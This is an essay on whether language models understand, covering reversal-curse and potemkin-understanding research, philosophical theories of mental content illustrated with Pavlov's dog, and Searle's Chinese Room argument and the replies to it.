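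Changing the training helps models answer reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama got 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions, but they had practised both directions, so they had not inferred one from the other.

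Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for this difference inside models. They trained models on sentences with words hidden anywhere in them, so that a model sometimes had to work out A from B. One model then correctly answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and another 45.0 per cent. When the training never hid the name needed for the answer, both scored 0. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately, much as Ai at first had to learn each one separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

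In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used no reversed facts. They added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a small model's rate of correct reversals rose from almost zero to 50 per cent.

A simplified example with one couple shows how this could work. The table gives the strength with which each name, as input, supports each name as output:

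| Input | Output: Alice | Output: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The link from Alice to Bob comes from "Alice's husband is Bob", and the links from each name to itself come from the added sentences. The untrained link from Bob back to Alice is x. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, training tends towards the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of size that is lower when the rows repeat one pattern. For this table it is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so training favours a link from Bob back to Alice. Without the added sentences, the smallest table has a 1 for Alice to Bob and zeros elsewhere.

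The model reverses the fact because one shared pattern takes less capacity to store than two. Finding a single pattern behind several facts is a reasonable description of learning a rule, though one could say that it has nothing to do with understanding marriage. The model also answered questions in a direction it had never been trained on.

Both of these 2026 studies used models of at most a few billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and ordinary training on new facts still produced the curse in them. The largest models have been trained on many more facts in both orders. They can also reason before they answer, for instance by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother. A current model's ability to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is therefore weak evidence of how it stores facts. A proper test needs facts that appeared in the model's training data in only one order.

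### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Reversal is only a small part of inferential role. A broader test is whether someone who can define a concept can also apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the lines did not rhyme. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

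Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept. A keystone is a valid test for a language model only if models don't misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do.

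The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The 32 concepts came from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Where the definition was correct, they failed 40 per cent of the time both when asked to produce an example to order and when asked to edit one. The reported failure rate for judging whether something was an example is 55 per cent, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100, so the models were actually wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

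The models' answers were also inconsistent. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it to classify the result in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases, and those of o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in fewer than 2 per cent. Training a model to reason may not remove the problem, though, because o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, in which models wrote and answered their own questions and then graded the answers.

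All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a retest on current ones. The figures show that in 2025 a model could define a term correctly and still use it incorrectly, so anyone examining a newer model has to rule out that possibility.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. This is a real gap, since Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. The post halves all the failure rates to undo the scaling, although only the rate for judging examples needed it. Its writer still thinks people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely but is a guess.

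### Would people pass?

Many physics students can state Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other with equal force, but still say that a lorry pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the lorry. By the benchmark's standard, these students have potemkin understanding of the law, so even for people, stating a definition correctly doesn't prove understanding.

This weakens the choice of keystone more than the argument behind it. The students' mistake is systematic. They think the heavier thing pushes harder, so a teacher can predict what they will get wrong next. A model that calls the same pair of words a rhyme in one conversation but not in another is not following a consistent rule like theirs. The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because people also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice in different words, and a beginner at poetry may well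 write a line that they can hear is bad. The beginner would usually cross it out before showing it to anyone, but GPT-4o could not do this unless someone asked it to check.

People also have trouble with reversal. Most can continue a song from any line but find it hard to say which line comes before it, and reciting the alphabet backwards is slow. Berglund and colleagues mention such cases but say they know of no human failure as complete as that of their models, which could not reverse the invented facts at all.

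A single lapse doesn't show that someone fails to understand a word, because people make mistakes even with words they understand. Brandom's parrot is different because it can do nothing with "red" except say it. A language model that explains a rhyme scheme, fails to follow it and then identifies the failure can do a good deal with the word "rhyme", though less than its explanation suggests.

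## What fixes what an internal state is about

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a language model did not show whether the original state stood for spiders or for the word "spider". Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of problem in simpler cases, including Pavlov's dog.

Suppose a dog has learned that a tone comes before meat powder. Its brain now enters a state, S, whenever the tone sounds, and S makes the dog salivate. S might be about the tone, the air vibrating at the dog's ear, the meat powder that is coming, or anything edible. Experiments on rats suggest that a cue can evoke a representation of a particular food, but this doesn't explain what makes a state a representation of food.

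### Why the causes of S don't settle it

Checking what causes S does not settle what S is about. On every training trial the tone sounded, the air at the ear vibrated, and the meat powder arrived and was edible, so the record fits all four descriptions.

An experimenter could separate some of these candidates. If earphones make the air vibrate in the same way, the dog enters S even though the loudspeaker is silent. If the dog's ears are blocked, S doesn't occur even though the tone sounds. The vibration is therefore a more dependable cause than the tone, and activity in the nerve from the ear is more dependable still. If a state were always about its most dependable cause, the dog could only have states about its own nerves. The meat powder arrives after S, so it can't cause S on that occasion.

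Neuroscientists face this choice with real cells. Geerse, in *Semanticizing the brain*, discusses cells in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus that respond strongly to a place or stimulus only after it has been paired with a shock. These cells might code for the shock, the pattern on the wall, pain, a threat, or something that calls for freezing. Geerse attributes the power of mental representation to this indeterminacy. It may well help link experiences, but if a state is vaguely about all these things, it is hard to tell when it is wrong.

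### Dretske's account of information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined "carrying information" exactly in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, S carries the information that F if the probability of F is 1 given S and less than 1 without S.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the dog enters S on 100 occasions, and that on some of them the cause is a phone with a similar ringtone:

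| What happened | Occasions | Does S carry this information? |
|---|---|---|
| The training tone sounded | 94 | No |
| The phone rang | 6 | No |
| One or the other sounded | 100 | Yes |
| Food followed | 85 | No |

(Dretske meant probabilities that follow from the laws of nature and the circumstances, and not just counts, but the counts illustrate the definition.)

Dretske demanded certainty because he held that if one event carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that a third has, then the first should also carry the information about the third. With a lower standard, this would fail. For example, if each of ten independent links in a chain preserves a message 94 per cent of the time, the message gets through the whole chain only about 54 per cent of the time.

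Because carrying information requires certainty, information can't be false. If S carries the information that the training tone sounded, then the tone did sound. If a phone can also set S off, S never carried that information. This is a problem because a state that means something should be able to *misrepresent*, which here means being about the tone and occurring when there is no tone.

The third row of the table raises what Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. When the phone rings and the dog enters S, we would naturally say that the dog has mistaken the phone for the tone. But S carries the information that the tone *or* the phone sounded. If that is what S means, the dog has made no mistake. Any apparent mistake can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to the list of things S is about.

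Many philosophers hold that an internal state can be wrong only if it has a function. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes this as the most popular approach, on which a state is in error when it has the function of carrying information but fails to carry it.

### What learning recruited S to do

Dretske's own version of this answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gets the function from learning. Before training, some state of the dog's brain already responded to the tone but had no effect on its saliva. During training, this state came to control salivation because of what it indicated, and indicating that thing became its function. If S indicated the tone, then S is about the tone, and it misrepresents when a phone sets it off. (The theory fits an animal rewarded for its actions better than it fits Pavlov's dog, which gets its food whether or not it salivates.)

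Fodor objected that training can't separate the tone from other things that would have had the same effect. The phone never rang during training, but if it had, the dog would have entered S too. So when learning recruited S, it already indicated that either the tone or the phone was sounding, and also that air was vibrating.

Further learning helps Dretske's account somewhat. Pavlov's laboratory taught dogs to distinguish very similar tones by giving food after only one of them. If a dog with this training still responds to the phone, its own history supplies a standard by which the response is wrong. Some ringtone will be so close to the food signal that no dog could hear the difference, but it would be odd to say that a dog had confused the two.

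In 1986 Dretske suggested another reply to the objection that the dog's internal state S could be about the vibrating air at its ears. Suppose the dog learns to enter S at a light and a smell as well as at the tone, and could go on learning new cues. Then no single pattern at its sense organs occurs every time it enters S, and the list of patterns has no fixed end. Only the food stays the same. This is a good reason to say that S is about something outside the dog, but it makes S about the food instead of the tone, and it doesn't help with a dog that has learned only one cue.

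### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor tried to explain what a mental symbol is about without relying on the dog's past. Someone who sees a horse on a dark night may mistake it for a cow and think COW. Horses cause this thought only because cows do, but cows would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a horse for one. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and on his theory it makes the symbol about cows rather than horses.

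For the dog, the test has two halves:

1. If the tone no longer caused S, the phone wouldn't cause it either, since it works only by sounding like the tone.
2. If the dog learned to ignore the phone, the tone would still cause S.

S is then about the tone, and the phone produces an error.

The vibrating air seems to pass the test better than the tone does. The tone causes S only by making the air vibrate, but vibrating air from earphones would cause S even if no loudspeaker existed. Fodor replied that the tone can cause S through many different patterns at the sense organs. A tone from across the room reaches the ear differently from one nearby, and the tone's effect on S doesn't depend on any one of these patterns.

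Pavlov's dog is the basis for another objection to Fodor's test. The dog salivates at the tone only because it salivates at food, and not the other way round. By the test, its salivation at the tone should mean food, which seems absurd. Fodor answered that one response must currently depend on the other. The dog needed food to learn to salivate at the tone, but after training, that response no longer depends on its response to food.

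This answer is less secure than it looks, because in the experiments on spoiled food the rats' response to the tone still depended on the food after training, whereas an animal that loses interest in a tone still eats. Fodor could reasonably reply that his theory applies only to symbols in thought, and that saliva isn't one. But then someone has to establish that S is a symbol before using asymmetric dependence to find out what S is about.

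### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan starts from what an internal state is for instead of what sets it off. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a state's content depends on the systems that use it, which philosophers often call its *consumers*. The state is about whatever must be true for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why animals have them. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

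The dog's salivary glands use S, and saliva helps the dog to eat only if food arrives, so on this account S is about food. This account differs from Dretske's on a test trial in which the experimenter sounds the tone but gives no food. S is then false if it is about food, but correct if it is about the tone.

No ancestor of the dog heard a laboratory tone, so natural selection can't have given S its function directly. Millikan argues that S derives its function from the mechanism of conditioning, which evolved because it produced states that prepared animals for food, danger and so on.

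But functions may not be exact enough to fix a state's content. Saliva helps with anything edible, which counts against S being specifically about meat powder. It also helps wash out sand and sour water, which Pavlov's assistants used alongside food. If the glands were the only consumer, S might be about anything that calls for saliva. However, the dog also turns to the place where it gets fed, which is useful only if food is coming. Looking at more consumers therefore narrows the content. It may never separate "food" from "something edible", but perhaps it doesn't need to, because a dog has little use for the distinction.

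A stranger objection concerns an exact copy of the dog that forms by chance. The copy would salivate at the tone like the original, but it has no history, so on Millikan's theory its S is about nothing. Millikan accepts this. On her theory, a heart that formed by chance would also pump blood without having the function of pumping it, and she is trying to explain the hearts and minds that actually exist. Her reply is consistent, but it means that what S is about makes no difference to what the dog does next.

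### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that no facts about a single creature could settle what it is responding to. In *The Second Person* (1992), he describes a dog that hears a bell, gets food, and soon salivates at the bell. He asks why anyone should call the bell the stimulus, when the vibrating air or the dog's nerve endings could equally be called that. If anything, he says, the nearest cause is the best candidate, since less can interrupt its effect.

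Davidson answers that the bell is the natural choice for *us*. The dog responds to the ringings as similar, we find them similar too, and we find the dog's responses similar. He called this *triangulation*, because the stimulus is where a line from the dog to the bell meets a line from us to the bell. He stressed that without a second creature responding to the first, "there can be no answer to ..." of what the first is responding to, rather than an answer that is hard to find out.

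Triangulation gives the dog's response an object, but Davidson didn't think it gave the dog a thought about the bell. The triangle doesn't show that the dog has the idea of an object in a shared space, which he held only creatures who communicate can have. In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson denies that dogs have beliefs. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, but a creature has the concept of a cat only if it can make sense of mistaking something for a cat. Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, quotes a similar remark that we can say a sunflower makes a mistake when it turns towards a lamp, but we don't suppose it can think it has made one.

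The second creature is supposed to make error possible. *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James, 2016) explains this with an example that the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal put to Davidson. Two people are looking towards a rabbit, but a tree hides it from one of them, so only the other reacts. This difference can show them that they have two views of one world, and that one view may be wrong. A creature alone has no such check, because whatever seems similar to it counts as similar.

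However, a second creature doesn't narrow things down as much as Davidson needs. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, imagines two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the news. Their exclamations share many causes: the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the event itself. Adding an observer to the dog's case rules out the air at the dog's ear, which doesn't reach the observer's, but it leaves the bell and the hand that rang it. The disjunction problem also returns, since the dog and the observer might both be responding to "this tone or that ringtone". We ignore such possibilities because we find some groupings natural. Ludwig objects that this relies on facts about our own minds, whereas Davidson was supposed to use only facts that don't presuppose any thoughts. The blog post *Triangulation* (2021) asks why one creature's sense of what is natural can't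 settle the matter if two creatures' can.

Ludwig also argues that a person can discover an error alone. For example, someone might take a shape on a hillside for a man, then walk closer and find a withered tree. A dog that runs to its bowl at the tone and finds it empty is in a slightly similar position, though it may be disappointed without thinking it was wrong.

James replies to this kind of criticism that, for Davidson, causes only make the bell available as something to talk about, and communication is also needed to pick it out. But Lynch points out that communicating involves an intention to be understood, and an intention already has content. Triangulation therefore can't explain how a creature without contentful states could come to have one. This doesn't contradict Davidson's view, since he openly denied that he was reducing thought to anything simpler.

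### Content as a gloss

S may have no content for a theory to find. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind in a 2025 book, summarised in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. In her view, a scientist can explain what a brain does by describing its causal processes, the computations they carry out, and the animal's normal surroundings. Saying that a state represents something adds a *gloss*, an informal description that suits a particular purpose. The scientist can then call the state accurate in some cases and mistaken in others, but only relative to that gloss.

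Egan's example is a state in a frog's brain that correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A researcher might choose "fly" to describe the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the frog survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Similarly, on Egan's view, someone who studies hearing might describe S as being about a sound, and someone who studies learning might describe it as being about food, without necessarily disagreeing.

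Orlandi (2026) is not persuaded, and argues in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that our inability to say exactly what a toad's brain cells represent doesn't imply that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. Some contents are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. For example, nobody would say that S is about thunder. By contrast, Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which tries to fix content by natural facts, yields a definite content only with the help of practical considerations. Both points seem right, since the facts about the dog exclude most candidates but leave more than one.

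William Ramsey is also a sceptic, but about fewer states. His *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) attacks what he calls the *receptor notion*, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey argues that such a state is just a relay, and that calling it a representation adds nothing to the causal explanation. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* notes that the receptor notion would also cover the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey does accept some representations as real, including the structured kind found in computational theories of mind. His *Defending Representation Realism* (2021) argues against deflationary views like Egan's.

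By Ramsey's standard, S is a relay if it only connects the tone to the salivary glands. Some conditioned states seem to do more, since a relay with one fixed output can't easily explain why the rats that lacked sodium approached the salt lever. Ward (2026) proposes that a state which directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. This condition fits the rats' case, but it would still leave open whether their state was about salt, a salty taste or something the body needed.

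### A state with content and a symbol understood

Dretske and Millikan would say that the conditioned dog's internal state S has content, though they could disagree about whether it is about the tone or the food. Fodor would agree that S has content if it is a mental symbol. Ramsey's answer would depend on what else S does in the dog. Egan would allow people to describe S as being about food when that is useful. Davidson would deny that the dog has any thoughts that S could be part of.

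Philosophers who accept that S is about food needn't say that the dog understands a symbol, because S may be about food without the dog taking the *tone* to stand for food. Millikan later described simple states that represent a fact and direct a response at the same time. S would fit that description well, because it would represent that food is coming and direct the dog to salivate. A person who understands the word "food" can think about yesterday's food, or food she will never eat, without getting ready for a meal. These accounts of S don't require the dog to be able to do that with the tone.

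## The Chinese Room argument and its replies

Most theories of how an internal state comes to be about something could apply to a computer as well as to a dog. The American philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the view he called *strong AI*, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for testing theories about the mind.

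Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one that is badly burnt, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer "no". Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants.

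### What happens in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, where the following happens:

1. He receives a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. He can apply the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules. These tell him which characters to send out in response to the ones that have come in.
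4. He follows the rules and passes the resulting characters out of the room.

Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions"; they call the characters he sends back "answers" and the English rules "the program". They also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

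With practice, the man in the room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would, and as well as he answers them in English. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine and thought that something with a different chemistry might also be able to understand, so he did not conclude that machines can't think. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, published in *Scientific American*, Searle (1990) separated the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether it could think just by running a program, and his argument is only about the second.

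### The formal version

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more formal version that Searle gave in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

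The room is there to support the third premise. Searle's critics disagree about where the argument fails:

| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Systems reply | The room's support for premise 3, because something other than the man might understand |
| Robot reply | The importance of the conclusion, because a program connected to the world has more than syntax |
| Brain simulator reply | Premise 3, at least for a program that copies a brain in detail |
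| Luminous room | Premise 3, as something that intuition can't establish |
| Running program objection | Premise 1, as a description of a program that is actually running |
| Other minds reply | The use of premise 2 to separate people from computers that behave in the same way |

The running program objection is that a program on a shelf does nothing, but a running computer is a physical system in which one event causes another. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

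Searle answered that the physical details can't matter to strong AI, because the same program can run on very different hardware, even a computer built from toilet paper and small stones. This is a good answer to the view that understanding depends on electronics, but it is less effective against the view that understanding depends on how the parts affect one another, since the stones and the electronics would have that in common.

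In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that nothing is a computer except relative to an observer. He claimed that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. Several critics replied that a computer must also respond correctly to different inputs. If someone presses a different key, a computer running WordStar shows a different letter, but the wall's molecules keep moving as before.

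### The systems reply

The systems reply holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and his notes, and that this system understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some people might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if a program with inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand things too.

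The first part of this response assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, the man would understand it too. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubted this. Parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, although the cricketer couldn't solve them.

The philosopher David Cole developed a related reply, the *virtual mind reply*, which holds that running the program might create a mind that is neither the man nor the whole system. Suppose people outside the room ask in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer won't describe Searle's breakfast. If the program can also answer in Korean, the apparent Korean speaker might express different memories and opinions and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole argued that neither apparent speaker could then be Searle, just as a character in a video game is not the console.

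Harnad and the physicist Roger Penrose reject the virtual mind reply. The reply is weaker than its defenders would like, because a novelist can also write convincing answers for two characters with different memories without creating two minds. But Cole makes a good case that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whether anything other than the man understands it.

Searle also had a point when he complained that his opponents' only reason for saying the system understands was its behaviour. A better reason would have to come from how the system processes symbols. If the man's notes contained a pattern that tracked hamburgers, and changing it changed the answers as expected, the Chinese subsystem would contain more than Searle allowed. The man would be unlikely to notice such a pattern while following the rules.

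### The robot reply

Defenders of the robot reply agree that a computer shut away in a room wouldn't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see things and act on them.

Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its limbs, but he knows neither fact. To him, the camera's input is just more symbols to manipulate. He also noted that anyone who makes the robot reply has already accepted that thinking isn't just manipulating symbols.

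Fodor thought that Searle was right about programs and wrong about robots. A man shuffling paper may be the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, but it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. (In 1991 he changed his position and argued that a man who carries out the steps isn't really running the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms.)

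Searle's reply also relies on the man's point of view, as his reply about memorising the rules did. If the robot damaged a city while Searle was following his rule book, nobody would say that he had decided to do it. So it is strange to judge what the robot's states are about by asking what he knows. On Dretske's or Millikan's theory, what those states are about depends on how they relate to things in the robot's surroundings, which a man who can't see out is badly placed to judge. Harnad accepted much of Searle's argument but thought that symbols need a connection to the world through the senses and action, an idea he developed into the symbol grounding problem.

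### Water pipes

The *brain simulator reply* is the most relevant to neural networks. It involves a hypothetical program that contains no information about restaurants but copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Proponents argue that if the computer doesn't understand the story, there is no reason to think that the Chinese speaker does.

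Searle found this reply odd coming from a supporter of strong AI, because strong AI's appeal was that people could study the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes copy the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to produce *intentionality*, the property of being about something.

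The argument has changed here. Searle could report from inside the original room that he didn't understand, but nobody can report from inside the pipes, and the man who works the valves is more like a maintenance worker than a reader. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle now depends on the intuition that waterworks don't understand. The German philosopher Leibniz had a similar intuition in the early eighteenth century. He imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain perception. But brains do understand, and someone who walked through an enlarged one would also see only cells and chemicals.

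Searle also compared the simulation with a computer model of a rainstorm, which doesn't leave anyone wet. The comparison works if understanding is like rain, but simulating some things produces the real thing. In 1948 Alan Turing described written instructions that would let a person play chess by following simple steps. If someone who had never heard of chess followed them in a locked room and passed the moves out, the opponent outside would be playing a real game and could lose it. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like chess, so neither comparison can settle the dispute.

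A thought experiment about gradual replacement challenges Searle more strongly. In the encyclopedia's version, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each one with an artificial neuron, which Searle controls by radio from his room. When a light comes on, he looks up what to do, and the artificial neuron releases the chemicals the old one would have released. The rest of Otto's brain works as before. Eventually Searle is operating the whole brain.

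Otto talks normally throughout. If he still understands English at the end, his understanding has survived the replacement of every neuron by a device that follows a rule book. If he doesn't, he must have lost it at some point, although neither he nor anyone else would have said anything was wrong. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described this second outcome in his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, writing that the person would go on speaking just as before, except that he would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

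Searle can answer this objection, because he allowed that an artificial device could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. The artificial neurons release real chemicals into a real brain, so perhaps they have the powers that matter. But then he needs to specify those powers. His critics think they are the powers neurons use to affect one another, and the water pipes could have equivalent ones. Searle argued that intentionality depends on biochemistry, as photosynthesis and milk production do, but he didn't identify the biochemistry involved.

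### The Chinese gym and the luminous room

By 1990 many researchers had moved from programs like Schank's to artificial neural networks, often called *connectionist* networks, whose units all work at the same time. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought the brain worked this way too. They agreed with Searle that the man in the room didn't understand Chinese, but thought this was because the room used the wrong kind of processing.

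Searle responded with the *Chinese gym*, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person acts as one unit in a connectionist network, passing signals to the others according to instructions. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, though none of them understands Chinese. Searle also argued that doing the calculations in parallel can't produce understanding, because a single person could do them all one after another.

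(The idea was not new. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do simple sums with binary numbers and pass the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.)

The gym is a weaker example than the room. One might expect the man in the room, who works alone, to know if he understood Chinese, but each person in the gym does only a tiny part of the work, so it would be surprising if any of them understood the result. The Churchlands observed that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. These neurons would wrongly doubt that they produced someone who understood English by squirting chemicals at one another.

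Size may also influence how people react to the gym. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if everyone on Earth took part, each person would have to play about ten of them. A gym that could do what a Chinese speaker's brain does would be far larger than a hall full of people, and it is doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about it. But Penrose considered a version the size of India and still thought it very implausible that disembodied understanding would arise.

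In *Could a machine think?*, published alongside Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990) made their main point with a thought experiment called the *luminous room*. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the thought experiment, a critic of his waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electromagnetic waves aren't enough to produce light, much as Searle concluded that syntax isn't enough to produce semantics.

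The critic is wrong because visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, while a hand can wave a magnet only a few times a second. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Similarly, a man with a rule book might be carrying out the right kind of process, but far too slowly, or with far too simple a program, for anyone to recognise it as understanding.

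Searle objected that light and magnets have physical powers, which Maxwell's theory describes, while formal symbols have none beyond producing the next step of the program. But his critics would repeat the running program objection, that the symbols in a running computer are physical states.

The luminous room shows that an argument with the same structure as Searle's can lead to a false conclusion, but not that Searle's own conclusion is false. Maxwell had independent evidence that light consists of electromagnetic waves, because the speed he calculated for them was very close to the measured speed of light. No comparable theory lets anyone calculate that a certain kind of processing produces understanding.

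Speed alone may not matter much. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Tim Maudlin disagreed about this. Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence, because an animal that thinks too slowly gets eaten, and Maudlin rejected that view. Meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people do would give no reason to doubt that people understand their own languages.

### Do learned weights count as rules?

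Schank's group wrote their program's rules by hand, but nobody writes rules about subjects such as hamburgers for a large language model. To run one, the man in the room would use a table to turn each character into a list of numbers. He would multiply these by the network's *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted, then add up the results and repeat the process through many layers. This would give him a score for each possible next character, and he would send out one with a high score. For a network with 100 billion weights, each character takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, which would take him over 6,000 years at one per second.

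In principle the argument still applies. It requires only that someone could carry out each step without knowing what any of it means, whether or not a programmer wrote the rules or the rules mention restaurants. Arithmetic is an extreme example of such steps. The philosopher Andy Clark thought that Searle was right about Schank's program and wrong about connectionist models, but Searle wrote that no purely formal principles would be enough for understanding.

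A computer also doesn't follow rules as the man does. He reads an instruction, understands it and obeys it, whereas nothing in a computer reads anything. A network's weights are not even instructions, since they only determine how strongly one number affects another. Computers and networks follow rules only in the sense that a rule correctly describes each step, and a brain might do that too. Searle accepted that brains run any number of programs in this sense, but denied that people understand things *because* of that. So the argument depends on whether the processes the rules describe could be enough for understanding, not on whether a network follows rules.

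Learning weakens Searle's supporting claim that any intentionality computers seem to have is solely in the minds of those who program and use them. The claim is plausible for a hand-written program in which someone chose a symbol to stand for restaurants. But nobody chose a direction in a Claude model to stand for spiders. Researchers had to discover it, and replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the model's answer because of how the model used the direction, regardless of what anyone called it. The direction's role in the model can't come from the programmers' interpretation, because they had none, though this doesn't prove that the direction is about spiders.

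### The room and the conditioned dog

Searle did not treat Pavlov's dog and the man in the Chinese Room alike, though they seem to have the same problem. Each gives the right response to a cue, supposedly without understanding it.

Searle mentioned dogs when he discussed the *combination reply*, which puts a detailed simulation of a brain inside a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that people would find it irresistible to ascribe intentionality to such a robot, until they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. By contrast, he thought it completely natural to ascribe intentionality to apes, monkeys and "domestic animals such as dogs", for two reasons. People can't make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and they can see that the animals have eyes, noses and skin much like their own, so they assume that similar causes are at work inside.

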